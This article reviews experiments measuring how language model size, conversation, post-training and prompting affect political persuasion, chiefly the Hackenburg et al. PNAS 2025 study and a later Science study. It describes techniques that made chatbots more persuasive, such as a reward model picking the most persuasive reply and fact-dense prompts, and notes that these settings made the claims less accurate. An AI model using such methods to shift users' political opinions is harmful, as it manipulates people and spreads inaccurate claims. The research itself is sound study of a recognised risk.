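# Diminishing persuasive returns from scaling language models: the 24-model experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues (PNAS 2025)

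## What was predicted, and how the experiment worked

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, and can then write answers, essays or arguments on request. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write short messages on American policy issues and tested the messages on 25,982 US adults. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages than smaller ones, but the gains shrank fast as size went up, and the biggest models of early 2024 were only slightly more persuasive than some models a tenth of their size or less.

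### The forecasts

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote on social media that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. Superhuman persuasion means changing people's minds or actions more effectively than the best human persuaders can. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News). He did not say when or why it would happen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises contests in 2026 in which models out-persuaded champion debaters. These results lend his forecast some support.

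Altman's company, OpenAI, had meanwhile defined levels of persuasion risk. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes how the company would monitor catastrophic risks from its models. Persuasion was one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and models acting on their own. A model rated "medium" if it persuaded about as well as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, and "high" if it matched a person who can change the course of a whole country. A "critical" model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI called a superhuman persuasive threat. The company committed to releasing only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and admitted that the thresholds were speculative. It also promised to forecast how each risk would develop, which requires some idea of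 how persuasiveness grows with model size.

Sixteen months later OpenAI took persuasion off the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are badly injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and the company judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. OpenAI's stated reasons concern the kind of harm persuasion does and don't include any measurement of how fast AI persuasion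 is improving.

Other companies did not follow. In September 2025 Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that Google DeepMind was adding a warning threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new Californian and European rules. This document lists "harmful manipulation" among its risks. It sets out graded levels for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

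Early evidence that better models are more persuasive came from *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study by Esin Durmus and colleagues with 3,832 participants, published in April 2024 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They picked 28 topics on which few people hold fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side of every topic. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, then rated the claim again. The change in rating was the argument's score. Anthropic tested five models from two lines, one of small, cheaper models and one of large models, and in both lines each new generation scored higher than the last. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the newest and most capable model, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those by human writers, to whom Anthropic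 had offered a bonus for the most persuasive work. The changes were small, and most participants either kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

Anthropic described this as a scaling trend, in which models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable. Its data cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of capability. Claude 3 differs from Claude 2 in training text, post-training (the later training that shapes how a model responds) and much else, and Anthropic does not disclose its models' sizes. The five rising scores also fit a steep climb about as well as one that is close to levelling off. Distinguishing these two patterns requires many models of known size that differ as little as possible in other ways.

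### What scaling means, and why it takes people to measure it

Size here means the number of parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The smallest model in the PNAS experiment has 70 million parameters, and the largest of known size has 72 billion, roughly a thousand times as many.

There were good reasons to suspect that larger models would be more persuasive. As language models grow, their errors in predicting the next word of ordinary text fall along a smooth curve, so engineers can fit the curve on small models and estimate how well a larger one will predict. These regularities are called scaling laws. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a later study led by Hackenburg, raises the concern that models might become ever more persuasive as computing power grows, just as they have become better at other things.

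Better prediction does not improve performance evenly across tasks. Larger models do worse on some tasks, and on others performance dips and then recovers as size increases. On still others, performance rises with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the size by the same factor. If going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds three points to a score, the next three points require going from 10 billion to 100 billion, which adds ten times as many parameters as the first step.

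For mathematics or factual questions, a researcher can find the shape of the curve cheaply by running every model on the same test and marking the answers. A message is persuasive only if it changes what people think, so measuring persuasion requires showing messages to people. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tried using models as the audience instead, but the models' scores did not correlate well with human ones. The researchers suspected that models favour their own arguments or are too easily swayed by whatever they have just read. Every point on a persuasion curve therefore requires hundreds of paid participants, which partly explains why nobody had drawn a detailed one before 2024.

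### Twenty-four models and 720 messages

Hackenburg and colleagues started with 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families: Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, mostly with the same architecture and similar training text, so comparing models within a family comes fairly close to isolating the effect of size.

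All 22 were base models, which have learned only to continue text and may well ignore a request. Developers address this with instruction tuning, a form of post-training on sample requests paired with good answers, but their methods differ and often go undisclosed. The team therefore tuned every model itself on the same 10,000 examples, after filtering out refusals. It wanted models that would comply with a request for persuasion without being specially trained to persuade well. A pilot with 2,325 people suggested that the tuning method made little difference. Versions of Llama-2-7B tuned on each of three public datasets did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from the version that Meta had tuned with far larger resources.

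The team also added the two most capable models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo from OpenAI and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic. It had to use both as their makers had tuned them, so the two models at the top of the range differ from the other 22 in post-training as well as in size. Neither company discloses its models' sizes, and the main analysis assumes 300 billion parameters for each. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the companies might have tuned persuasiveness down, which would make size look less useful than it is. They thought this unlikely, because such tuning would probably harm creative writing and argument in general, and because both models complied fully with the requests for political messages. Commercial post-training could equally have made these two models more persuasive, in which case the curve overstates the effect of size, although the pilot showed no such benefit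 from Meta's post-training.

The team then gave each model three plainly worded prompts for each of ten policy positions, asking for a persuasive argument of around 200 words. The prompts differed slightly in wording because models can react to trivial changes in a request. This produced 30 messages per model and 720 in all. The team used all the output, including the incoherent and off-topic text from the smallest model, Pythia-70M. Including such text matters for explaining why larger models did better.

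The positions included work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), more privatisation of veterans' healthcare, tighter border restrictions, maintaining foreign aid and abolishing the electoral college. Hackenburg and colleagues took all ten from a 2023 study by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, which had already shown that people could be persuaded on these issues and that neither party's supporters held extreme views on them. This makes sense for comparing models, because all models look alike on an issue where nobody changes their mind. It also means the absolute effects are for opinions that are fairly easy to change.

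### Who read what

The team recruited people between 9 April and 17 May 2024 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person answered some background questions, passed an attention check and got one of the ten issues at random. A second random draw assigned 75% of people to an AI-written message, 5% to a human-written one and 20% to no message. The messages were static texts that people read once and could not reply to, much like a campaign email or a social media post.

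The AI readers did not spread evenly over the 24 models. The team sorted the models into four size groups and gave each group the same number of readers, although one group held fourteen models and two groups held only two each. Multiplying out the probabilities gives approximately these numbers:

| Size group | Models | Readers per model | Readers per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (70 million to 7 billion parameters) | 14 | 350 | 12 |
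| Medium (9 to 40 billion) | 6 | 810 | 27 |
| Large (69 to 72 billion) | 2 | 2,440 | 81 |
| Extra-large (GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus) | 2 | 2,440 | 81 |

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readers, so the result for a small model is more than two and a half times as noisy as the result for a large one. If people's answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average for a small model has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, compared with about 1 point for GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus.

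The paper's most quotable comparison is that messages from Qwen1.5-7B, one of the small models, were not significantly less persuasive than those from Claude 3 Opus. But about 350 people read Qwen's messages, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of two points. A curve fitted to all 24 models is more reliable than any such pairing, because the errors of the fourteen small models partly cancel out.

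### From answers to an effect

Participants read a message, or nothing if they were in the control group, and then answered four questions about the position, which together gave a score from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the average score of people who read a message minus the average score of the control group. If the control group averages 50 and the readers average 56, the effect is 6 percentage points. The same figure can come from many people moving slightly or a few moving a long way, so it does not mean that 6% of readers changed sides.

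Anthropic had asked people for their opinion both before and after they read a message, and worried that they might stick close to their first rating or shift in order to seem open-minded. Asking only once, after the message, removes the first problem and eases the second, but it requires a much larger sample because nobody's answer can be compared with an earlier one. The design also depends on people not quitting after they see their message, since a bad message might drive off one kind of reader more than another. Only 188 people quit. The highest rate was 2.17%, for Pythia-70M. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, reports that this was eight people.

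The team preregistered a two-stage analysis. In the first stage, they estimated a separate effect for each message by comparing its readers' scores with those of the control group for the same issue. They adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge, which removes some differences of opinion unrelated to the message. For a small model, each estimate rests on about a dozen readers and is of very little use on its own.

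The second stage pooled the estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis, a method that researchers more often use to combine separate studies. It gives more weight to the more precise estimates. "Random effects" means that it does not assume one true effect behind them all: some issues are easier to move people on, some models are better than their size would suggest, and some messages are simply good. It also allows for the fact that all messages on an issue share one control group, so that an unusually hostile control group would make every message on that issue look effective at once. In outline, with *N* for a model's parameter count and ln for the natural logarithm, the equation is:

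effect of a message = *a* + *b* × ln(*N* / 37.9 billion) + issue + model + message + sampling error

The term *a* is the effect for a model of 37.9 billion parameters, the average size in the sample. The term *b* is how much the effect changes with model size, which may vary from issue to issue.

### The average effect and the human benchmark

The estimate of *a* is 5.77 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.07 to 7.48. Fourteen of the 24 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the "average" model is bigger than most of them. The estimate is a point on the fitted line, not the mean of the 24 models' results.

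The interval is wide for an experiment with nearly 26,000 people, mainly because there were only ten issues and the effect differed a good deal between them, with a standard deviation of 2.32 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found a relatively small effect on affirmative action, for example, and a much larger one on veterans' healthcare. Adding another ten issues would have narrowed the interval considerably, far more than adding another 26,000 participants. The effect varied even more between single messages, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points, so which message a person saw could easily matter more than which of two good models had written it.

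For a human benchmark, the team used ten messages, one per issue, from the study by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, which had already found them persuasive. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than these messages. They are a fair benchmark for competent writing, but the writers were researchers, and nobody had picked them as the best persuaders available. With only ten messages and some 1,300 readers, the experiment could also have missed a difference of about a point in either direction. The result supports the claim that models had reached the level of decent human advocacy by spring 2024. It doesn't show how they compared with the most persuasive humans, which is the comparison Altman's forecast was about.

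The sample leaned liberal, Democratic and female. Hackenburg and colleagues replied that if such people are easier to persuade, this would most likely inflate every message's effect by a similar amount, which need not change the shape of the curve. They also cited earlier work in which survey experiments on volunteer samples gave much the same results as nationally representative ones. The first argument holds if these participants are more receptive to every message. It fails if people on Prolific respond especially to polished prose, because the skew would then inflate the larger models' effects more than the smaller models'. The team also measured opinions immediately after the message, so the experiment could not detect whether better arguments have longer-lasting effects.

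## How persuasiveness changed with model size

In the team's equation, the coefficient *b* came out at 1.26 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.87, as Hackenburg and colleagues report. This is how much the persuasive effect rises when the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count goes up by one, which happens each time the count grows by a factor of about 2.7. To convert the figure to another factor, multiply it by that factor's natural logarithm:

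| Change in size | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.87 | 0.45 to 1.30 |
| Tenfold increase | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| From 7 billion to 300 billion | 4.7 | 2.4 to 7.0 |

The last row covers the increase in size from a model like Qwen1.5-7B to the assumed size of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* later found that persuasiveness in conversations rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, the estimated amount of calculation used in a model's main training.

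The height of the line at any one size is less certain than these differences between sizes. Hackenburg and colleagues attach the average effect of 5.77 points to a model of 37.9 billion parameters, which is the plain average of the 24 sizes. But the team centred the logarithm of size, and if they did this by subtracting the average logarithm, the 5.77 points belong to a model of about 6 billion parameters. The smaller size looks more likely because it gives Pythia-70M a predicted effect of about zero, whereas the larger gives about minus 2 points, which would mean that the model's garbled text turned readers against the position. The slope is the same either way, so the differences between sizes don't change.

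The slope persisted when the team adjusted for differences between model families, so it does not merely reflect Qwen being better than Pythia. It also persisted when they excluded Pythia-70M, whose messages readers were much more likely to identify as AI-written. Parameter count predicted persuasiveness far better than the amount of text a model had learned from, which is another common measure of scale.

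### Some issues had much steeper slopes

The slope varied between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average of 1.26. If slopes are normally distributed, persuasiveness should rise by between 0.9 and 4.9 points per tenfold increase in model size on about two-thirds of issues, and it might not rise at all on a few.

In the 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the ten issues separately. The curve flattened early for affirmative action, where messages had little effect, but persuasiveness kept rising with model size for longer on veterans' healthcare, where messages had much more effect. They offered two possible explanations. Size might matter more on some issues, or it might matter equally on all of them in relative terms. For example, if doubling a model's size adds 1 point where messages work well and half a point where they work badly, the proportional gains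 are similar.

If the proportional reading is right, issues with larger average effects should also have steeper slopes. The estimated correlation between the two is 0.35, which is consistent with this, but its 95% interval runs from −0.43 to 0.86, and ten issues are too few to tell. Either way, a forecast based on the average slope could be badly wrong for a particular issue.

### Diminishing per parameter, steady per tenfold

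The preregistered curve is log-linear, meaning that predicted persuasiveness rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in model size. On a graph with an ordinary size axis, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. Its slope at size *N* is *b*/*N*, where *b* is the coefficient on the natural log of size. Adding a billion parameters therefore raises predicted persuasiveness by about 0.17 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, but by about 0.004 points for a 300-billion-parameter model. On a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies size by ten, the same curve is a straight line. Hackenburg and colleagues print the two graphs side by side.

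Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) discusses a well-known graph of this kind, which OpenAI published when it released its o1 model in September 2024. The graph plotted the model's accuracy on competition mathematics against computing power, and OpenAI described the result as smooth improvement. The computing axis was logarithmic, so the straight line meant that each equal gain in accuracy required many times more computing power than the last. The essay concludes that progress over time can be impressive even when progress per unit of resource is poor, because companies have kept multiplying the resources. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much computing power as the one before.

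If the log-linear curve held indefinitely, a developer that made each generation of models ten times larger than the last would gain 2.9 points of persuasiveness per generation, or almost 9 points over three generations. Returns would still diminish sharply relative to cost, because each 2.9-point gain would require a model ten times larger.

Developers stopped making their leading models larger, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that the leading models after GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were about a tenth the size of those two, with the largest at around 400 billion parameters. The estimates for closed models are uncertain, but they suggest that parameter count soon became a poor guide to how good the newest models were, which limits what any curve based on parameter count can forecast.

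### Claude 3 Opus against Qwen1.5-7B

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the best models of early 2024 as only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth their size or smaller. This is hard to reconcile with their own fitted line, on which a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, half the average effect of 5.77, and an increase from 7 to 300 billion parameters adds 4.7. Their description fits better with the direct comparisons between models, in which Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B.

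A non-significant difference is not evidence that two models are equally persuasive, especially when one had only about 350 readers. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, the margin of error for the difference between these two models is at least 2.8 points, so a real advantage of that size for Claude 3 Opus would fail to reach significance about half the time. To show that the models were equally persuasive, the team would have needed a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference large enough to matter.

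A real gap of 4.7 points would usually have been statistically significant in this comparison, so Qwen1.5-7B was probably more persuasive than the line predicts for its size. This isn't surprising, since the meta-analysis found that models typically depart from the line by about 1 point. But Qwen1.5-7B stands out from fourteen small models because it did well, and the best of fourteen noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Llama-2-13B, which Hackenburg and colleagues also name as about as persuasive as the two leading models, is the better example because it had more than twice as many readers.

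A well-made model of 7 to 13 billion parameters can be nearly as persuasive as the best models of early 2024, but the average model of that size was not.

### Does the curve level off?

A log-linear curve has no maximum. To find out whether persuasiveness might have one, the team fitted five curves to readers' individual answers and compared them by AIC, BIC and cross-validation error. AIC and BIC measure how well a curve fits the data, with a penalty for each adjustable constant. Lower scores are better, and only the differences between curves' scores matter. To calculate the cross-validation error, the team left out one language model at a time, fitted the curve to the other 23 and measured its error on the one left out.

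The log-logistic curve had the lowest AIC (187,905.62) and BIC (187,937.14). It is S-shaped in the logarithm of model size and levels off towards a maximum. The table shows how much higher the AIC and BIC were for the other curves.

| Curve | As size grows | AIC above best | BIC above best | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Levels off | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Levels off | 2.85 | 2.85 | 1.39 |
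| Log-linear | Adds the same number of points per tenfold increase | 9.43 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Power law | Adds the same percentage per tenfold increase | 11.33 | 3.45 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Levels off | 95.43 | 87.55 | 3.17 |

Only the saturating growth curve is clearly wrong. The log-logistic curve scores substantially better than the log-linear one by AIC, but almost no better by BIC, which penalizes the extra constant in the S-shaped curves more heavily. The cross-validation errors of the top four curves are close together. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement over some of the other curves is "not dramatic".

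The curves are nearly indistinguishable up to 300 billion parameters but diverge quickly beyond that. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. Under the power law, the gain could be as much as 5 points. The preregistered slope gives gains of 2.9 points at 3 trillion and 5.8 at 30 trillion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the difference between 1 point and 5 can matter a great deal in an election.

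The claim that persuasion is close to a ceiling therefore depends on preferring the log-logistic curve, and the evidence for that curve is weak. The team had not preregistered the comparison of curves. In its preregistered analysis, it added quadratic and cubic terms, which would let the line bend, and found no evidence that they improved the prediction. The log-logistic curve's AIC advantage also looks inflated, because the comparison used the answers of about 19,500 readers without the main analysis's random effects for issue, model and message. Readers of messages from the same model are all exposed to that model's quirks, so for estimating the shape of the curve the experiment has closer to 24 observations than 19,500.

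Any levelling-off at the top also depends heavily on GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which had different post-training from the rest and whose sizes are guesses. Cross-validation does little to test this part of the curve. The team assumed the same size for both models, so whenever it left one out, the fit still included the other at that size.

The team chose 300 billion parameters as a cautious lower bound and repeated the comparison with 1.7 trillion, a figure from unconfirmed reports about GPT-4. The larger figure strengthened the case for the S-shaped curves, with AIC leads of 15 to 25, because moving the two highest points to the right without raising them makes the curve look flatter at the end.

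But the 1.7 trillion figure may count total parameters, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues define size as the number of active parameters. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) describes a leaked report in which GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, mostly divided among 16 "experts" of about 111 billion each, only two of which work on any given piece of text. Those two have about 222 billion parameters, and the parts of the model that are always in use add some more, so if the leak is right, 300 billion is a fair estimate and not a lower bound. The leak concerns only the original GPT-4, though, not GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. If either has fewer than 300 billion active parameters, the curve is steeper at the top than the team assumed, and the evidence for a ceiling is weaker.

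### From "scaling law" to "diminishing returns"

Hackenburg and colleagues made stronger claims in their June 2024 preprint than in the paper published in March 2025, although the sample, the slope and its interval are identical in both. The preprint's title referred to evidence of a "log scaling law", and they wrote that there "is an imminent ceiling" on how much more persuasive larger models could become with static messages. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a logarithm grows without limit. The published title mentions only diminishing returns, and the paper adds a comparison of five curves, three of which have a ceiling.

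Hackenburg and colleagues also made the rest of the wording more careful for publication. In the abstract, they changed "barely" more persuasive to "only slightly" when comparing leading models with much smaller ones, and changed the prediction that further scaling "will not much increase" persuasiveness to "may not much increase". In the preprint, they wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, but in the published version they called it a "potential mediator".

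### Were the larger models just better at following instructions?

A mediator is an intermediate step through which one thing affects another. Task completion is a score from 0 to 3 for whether a message meets the basic requirements of the task. A message gets one point if its spelling, punctuation and grammar are mostly correct, one if it is mostly about the assigned issue, and one if it mostly argues for the assigned side.

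Two of the researchers independently rated 200 messages on these criteria and agreed on 581 of 600 judgments. A third settled the disagreements. GPT-4 then rated the same messages and matched the human ratings 96% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the right side. The team considered this good enough to let GPT-4 score all 730 messages, including the ten written by humans.

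Of all the features the team measured, only this score significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Message length, vocabulary variety, readability, moral language and emotional language did not. The sample of 24 models may have been too small to detect weaker effects from these features.

Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. A low average means that many messages were unreadable, off topic or on the wrong side. Gibberish doesn't change opinions, but a coherent argument for the wrong side can push readers away from the assigned position and cancel out a message that worked. A model that argues fluently but picks the wrong side half the time would score 2.5 and might have no net persuasive effect.

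Larger models scored higher on task completion, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores. When the team added task completion to the main analysis, the coefficient for size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant, while task completion remained a significant predictor. This result would be expected if larger models persuaded more only because they more reliably produced a usable message. Bocconi University, where Röttger works, presents this explanation as established in its summary, writing that the leading models' edge "wasn't due to some rhetorical magic".

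The evidence does not firmly establish that task completion explains why larger models were more persuasive. The analysis was exploratory, and the team randomly assigned readers to messages, but not sizes or task-completion scores to models. A model that stays on topic is probably also better at choosing facts, ordering an argument and anticipating objections, and any of these skills could account for the result instead. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to hold the inference "lightly".

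Size and task completion rise together, so a regression on 24 models cannot easily separate their effects. One of two closely related predictors can lose significance even when its true effect is well above zero. A cleaner check would be to drop every message that scored below 3, leaving only those that were legible, on topic and on the right side, and then refit the curve. This would be a fair comparison because readers were randomly assigned to individual messages, and the team has published all 720 messages along with its data. If larger models still did better, task completion could not be the whole explanation.

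The task-completion explanation and the log-logistic curve both rely on the same contrast between small models that often failed at the task and larger ones that rarely did, so they are not two independent reasons to expect a ceiling. One of the team's checks left out Pythia-70M, but this removes only the worst of the failing models.

Hackenburg and colleagues' forecast depends on task completion being the reason larger models persuade more. If it is, future models will gain little from it, because the best ones already get the maximum score. But the score doesn't measure improvements in argument quality beyond that point, since a dull, correct leaflet and a brilliant speech would both score 3. Larger models might still produce better arguments, though a 200-word message leaves little room for them.

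## Conversation, post-training and information compared with scale

A model can do more in a conversation than in a 200-word message, because it can answer objections and add new facts for as long as the person keeps replying. Hackenburg and colleagues left conversation, training for persuasion and better prompting to future research. Hackenburg and Tappin then led a study of all three, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in Science in December 2025.

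### Three experiments in Britain

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with British adults on Prolific. Participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated the position again. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or dogs. The researchers calculated the persuasive effect as in the PNAS experiment, but also adjusted for each participant's first rating. In all, they tested 19 models on 707 positions.

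The headline sample of 76,977 counts people once for each experiment they joined. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) also gives nearly 77,000 participants, but the researchers report 42,357 different people in their methods section. The comparisons within each experiment still hold because the researchers assigned people at random each time. But many participants had probably talked with a persuasive chatbot in an earlier experiment, which may have changed how they responded.

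The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Points added | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| Ten times the effective compute, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten times the effective compute, same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
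| Ten times the effective compute, developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward model, two open Llama models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model, developers' own models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

### Conversation against a static message

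A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9. The researchers report that conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure is right, but GPT-4o's gain of 2.94 points over 6.1 is 48%, not 41%.

When the researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment a month later, the advantage had almost disappeared. Conversations with GPT-4o still had an effect of 3.17 points, 36% of the original effect, while the static message had an effect of 3.00 points, half of its original effect. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a remaining advantage of about one point for conversation, but the clear evidence that conversation works better comes from measurements taken minutes after it ended.

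Participants needed to complete only two turns to be paid, but they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers think this suggests people found the conversations engaging. They are less sure that people would keep up a demanding political discussion with a chatbot outside a survey.

### Scale helped, but less clearly among commercial models

The researchers measured scale by effective compute. To separate the effect of scale from that of post-training, they tuned ten open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.1 families on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved opinion by 1.24 points and the largest, Llama-3.1-405B, by 8.70.

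As in the PNAS experiment, it is hard to tell whether the trend is straight or curved. The researchers kept a straight line because a flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better. Among the uniformly tuned models, though, the curve's advantage was close to significant, and the individual results suggest some flattening. In the first experiment, a simple line fitted to the five models with the least compute rises by about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.5 for the five with the most.

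A slope of 1.5 among the larger models is still hard to reconcile with the idea that size matters only until a model can reliably complete the task. Llama-3.1-8B can presumably stay on topic and argue for its assigned side, yet in the second experiment it moved opinion by 5.93 points, compared with 7.64 for Llama-3.1-405B, which had about 50 times the compute. Larger models seem to gain something beyond basic competence, at least in conversation.

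The other seven models came with their developers' own post-training, and among them the researchers found no reliable effect of scale. The estimate was 0.32 points, but its interval is wide enough to include a slope as steep as the one among the uniformly tuned models. In a direct test, the slope was shallower for the developers' models by 1.39 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72 that barely excludes zero. The compute figures for most of these models are also outside estimates.

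Post-training probably explains much of the scatter. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok-3 (9.05), although Grok-3 was trained with an estimated 12 times as much compute. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.62 points. In a direct comparison across all the conditions of the third experiment, the two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining 3.5 points from scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute. This comparison isolates the effect of post-training only if the two versions were otherwise trained the same way. That is plausible for two releases under one name, but OpenAI does not disclose enough to confirm it.

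### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The researchers also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. One method left the chatbot itself unchanged and added a reward model, a second model that scores possible answers. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies. The reward model used the conversation so far to predict how far each reply would move the person's opinion by the end, and selected the reply with the highest score. The researchers had trained it on more than 56,000 earlier conversations for which they knew how much people had changed their minds.

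Using a reward model raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.93 to 8.97 points, a gain of 51%. This made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment, and more persuasive than Llama-3.1-405B without a reward model. Training the Llama models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not significant.

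The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems in this way. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so a far larger model was choosing the small model's replies. The training data also came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The result shows that a small model can write persuasive replies if something else can identify them, but not that it can persuade as well as a large model on its own.

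The method helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

### Facts worked better than personal details

In each conversation the model followed one of eight prompts. The basic one instructed it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others instructed it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out their views before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing. The most effective prompt, which instructed the model to use plenty of facts and evidence, had an average effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, though people may respond less well to these techniques when a machine uses them.

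Prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75% among developers' own models. They randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change an argument's tone and structure. Claim density also explains little of the reward model's effect on the Llama models. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which would predict a gain of about a third of a point at 0.3 points per claim, but the actual gain was 2.32 points.

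Personalisation, which many people fear most, had a small effect. The researchers gave some models the person's initial rating and reasons for it, and in later experiments they added details such as age, education and party. They tried putting this information into the prompt, the training data and the reward model, but none of these methods added as much as one point.

The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations. The average measured effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Getting the extra 6.5 points from scale alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute, assuming persuasion increased with scale at the overall rate.

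### More persuasive settings were less accurate

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. The more persuasive settings generally did worse:

- With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.
- The same model's accuracy was about 12.5 percentage points lower overall than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version.
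- The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points.

Scale itself did not have this cost. Among the uniformly tuned models, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The persuasion does not seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, its accuracy fell by another 2.5 percentage points but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

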